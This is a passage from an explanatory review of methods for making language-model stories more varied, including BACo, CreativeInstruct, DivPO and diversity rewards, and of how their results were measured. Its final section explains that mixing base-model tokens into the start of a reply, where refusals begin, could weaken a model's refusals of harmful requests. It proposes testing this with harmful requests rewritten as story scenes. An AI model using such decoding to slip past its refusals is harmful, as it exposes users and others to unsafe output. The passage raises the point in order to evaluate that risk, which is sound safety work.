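Human readers saw a much smaller difference. Seven annotators rated how fundamentally the stories differed, beyond changes to names, and gave avoidance decoding 3.48 out of 5 and top-k 3.38. Ratings varied so much between annotators that this gap means little. The annotators also rated the text's soundness, giving avoidance decoding 3.06 and top-k and top-p about 4. The text deteriorated more as the number of versions grew, and each new version took longer to write.

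This design would suit a Retry button, since its penalty could make each new passage differ from the ones the player rejected. But a retry usually involves the same characters, and the penalty could also make the model less likely to reuse their names.

### New plots or new words?

Chung and colleagues have the best evidence of new plots from human judges among the original studies, because their judges compared summaries. The tests of DivPO and conformative decoding don't separate new plots from new wording. A later test of BACo used whole stories.

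Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, had a language model reduce each story to a graph of its characters, places and events, linked by who did what and what came next. Labels such as "Character1" replace the names. The language model then estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another:

distance = changes needed / size of the larger graph

If one story about the inn has 10 elements and another has the same 10 plus a betrayal that adds 4 more, the distance between them is 4/14, or 0.29, and renaming Mara doesn't change it.

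They also used BACo to write 12,000 answers, marked the passages that came from the base model, and fine-tuned assistants on the marked answers. The fine-tuned assistants produce the markers themselves, so they can switch into a freer style without a second model. The table shows the average distance between stories for the same prompt.

| Model | Assistant | BACo | CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
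| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 | 0.476 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 | 0.370 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 | 0.395 | 0.498 |

BACo made plots slightly more varied in two models and less varied in the other two. This is hard to reconcile with its original results on turning points, although the two studies used different measures and the original study tried many thresholds. CreativeInstruct did better in all four models, and people found its stories more creative than the assistant's in 70.3% of comparisons. But its stories were less relevant to the prompt in every case, falling from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5 for Llama. As with the bear prince, stories that stray from the prompt will also differ more from one another.

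*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* argues that earlier fixes looked successful because researchers measured surface features. It finds that stories from models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity still converge on similar emotional arcs and types of opening. For example, stories with very different characters might all open with the weather and end in reconciliation. Karouzos and colleagues give another reason to distrust word counts. In their OLMo models, variety of wording stayed level or rose during post-training while variety of meaning fell.

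More recent training methods try to vary more than wording. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward quality and variety of meaning together. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward particular features of a story. They first train a base model on more fiction and restore its ability to follow instructions, then use reinforcement learning on groups of stories written for the same prompt. A story that meets a minimum standard of quality gets a higher reward if its group is spread evenly across genres, styles and tones, and if few other stories in the group share its names. In the simplest version, the reward for names is 1 minus the average share of the other stories that use each name. For example, suppose a story in a group of five has characters named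 Mara and Oda. If two of the other four stories also use Mara and none use Oda, the reward is 1 − (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.75.

One method that targets genre raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average over the alternatives. But stories in different genres could still repeat plot details, such as a lighthouse keeper finding the same secret letter in both a romance and a horror story. An even spread of genres could also annoy a player who asked for a sea mystery.

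None of these story tests had a player steering the plot, and most used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that variety in stories beginning "Once upon a time" mostly fell as instruction-tuned models got larger, so gains in variety in small models may not carry over to the larger models used in commercial games.

### What happens to safety

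The studies that introduced deviation-weighted training, DivPO, BACo, conformative decoding and avoidance decoding did not measure harmful output. Chung and colleagues trained base models only on Reddit stories, so their models had no safety training that the method could weaken. Those models produced more varied stories than GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that a model can be that varied and still refuse harmful requests. The DivPO study started from a finished assistant, so it could have tested this directly by checking whether the assistant still refused the same requests after the new training.

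BACo inserts words from a base model into another model's replies without retraining either one. The BACo paper argues that retraining a model for variety can damage its safety. But the base model never learned to refuse, and BACo uses its words most at the start of a reply, where refusals usually begin. The paper warns that greater diversity might amplify harmful output, and recommends a content filter.

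Conformative decoding may carry less of this risk. If the assistant gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 96%, top-p at 0.95 removes every other word before the base model has any influence. When that probability is lower, other words can remain, and the base model could still make complying more likely. A first test of both decoding methods could use the 353 harmful requests from Zhang and colleagues' check of verbalized sampling, ideally with some rewritten as scenes in a story.
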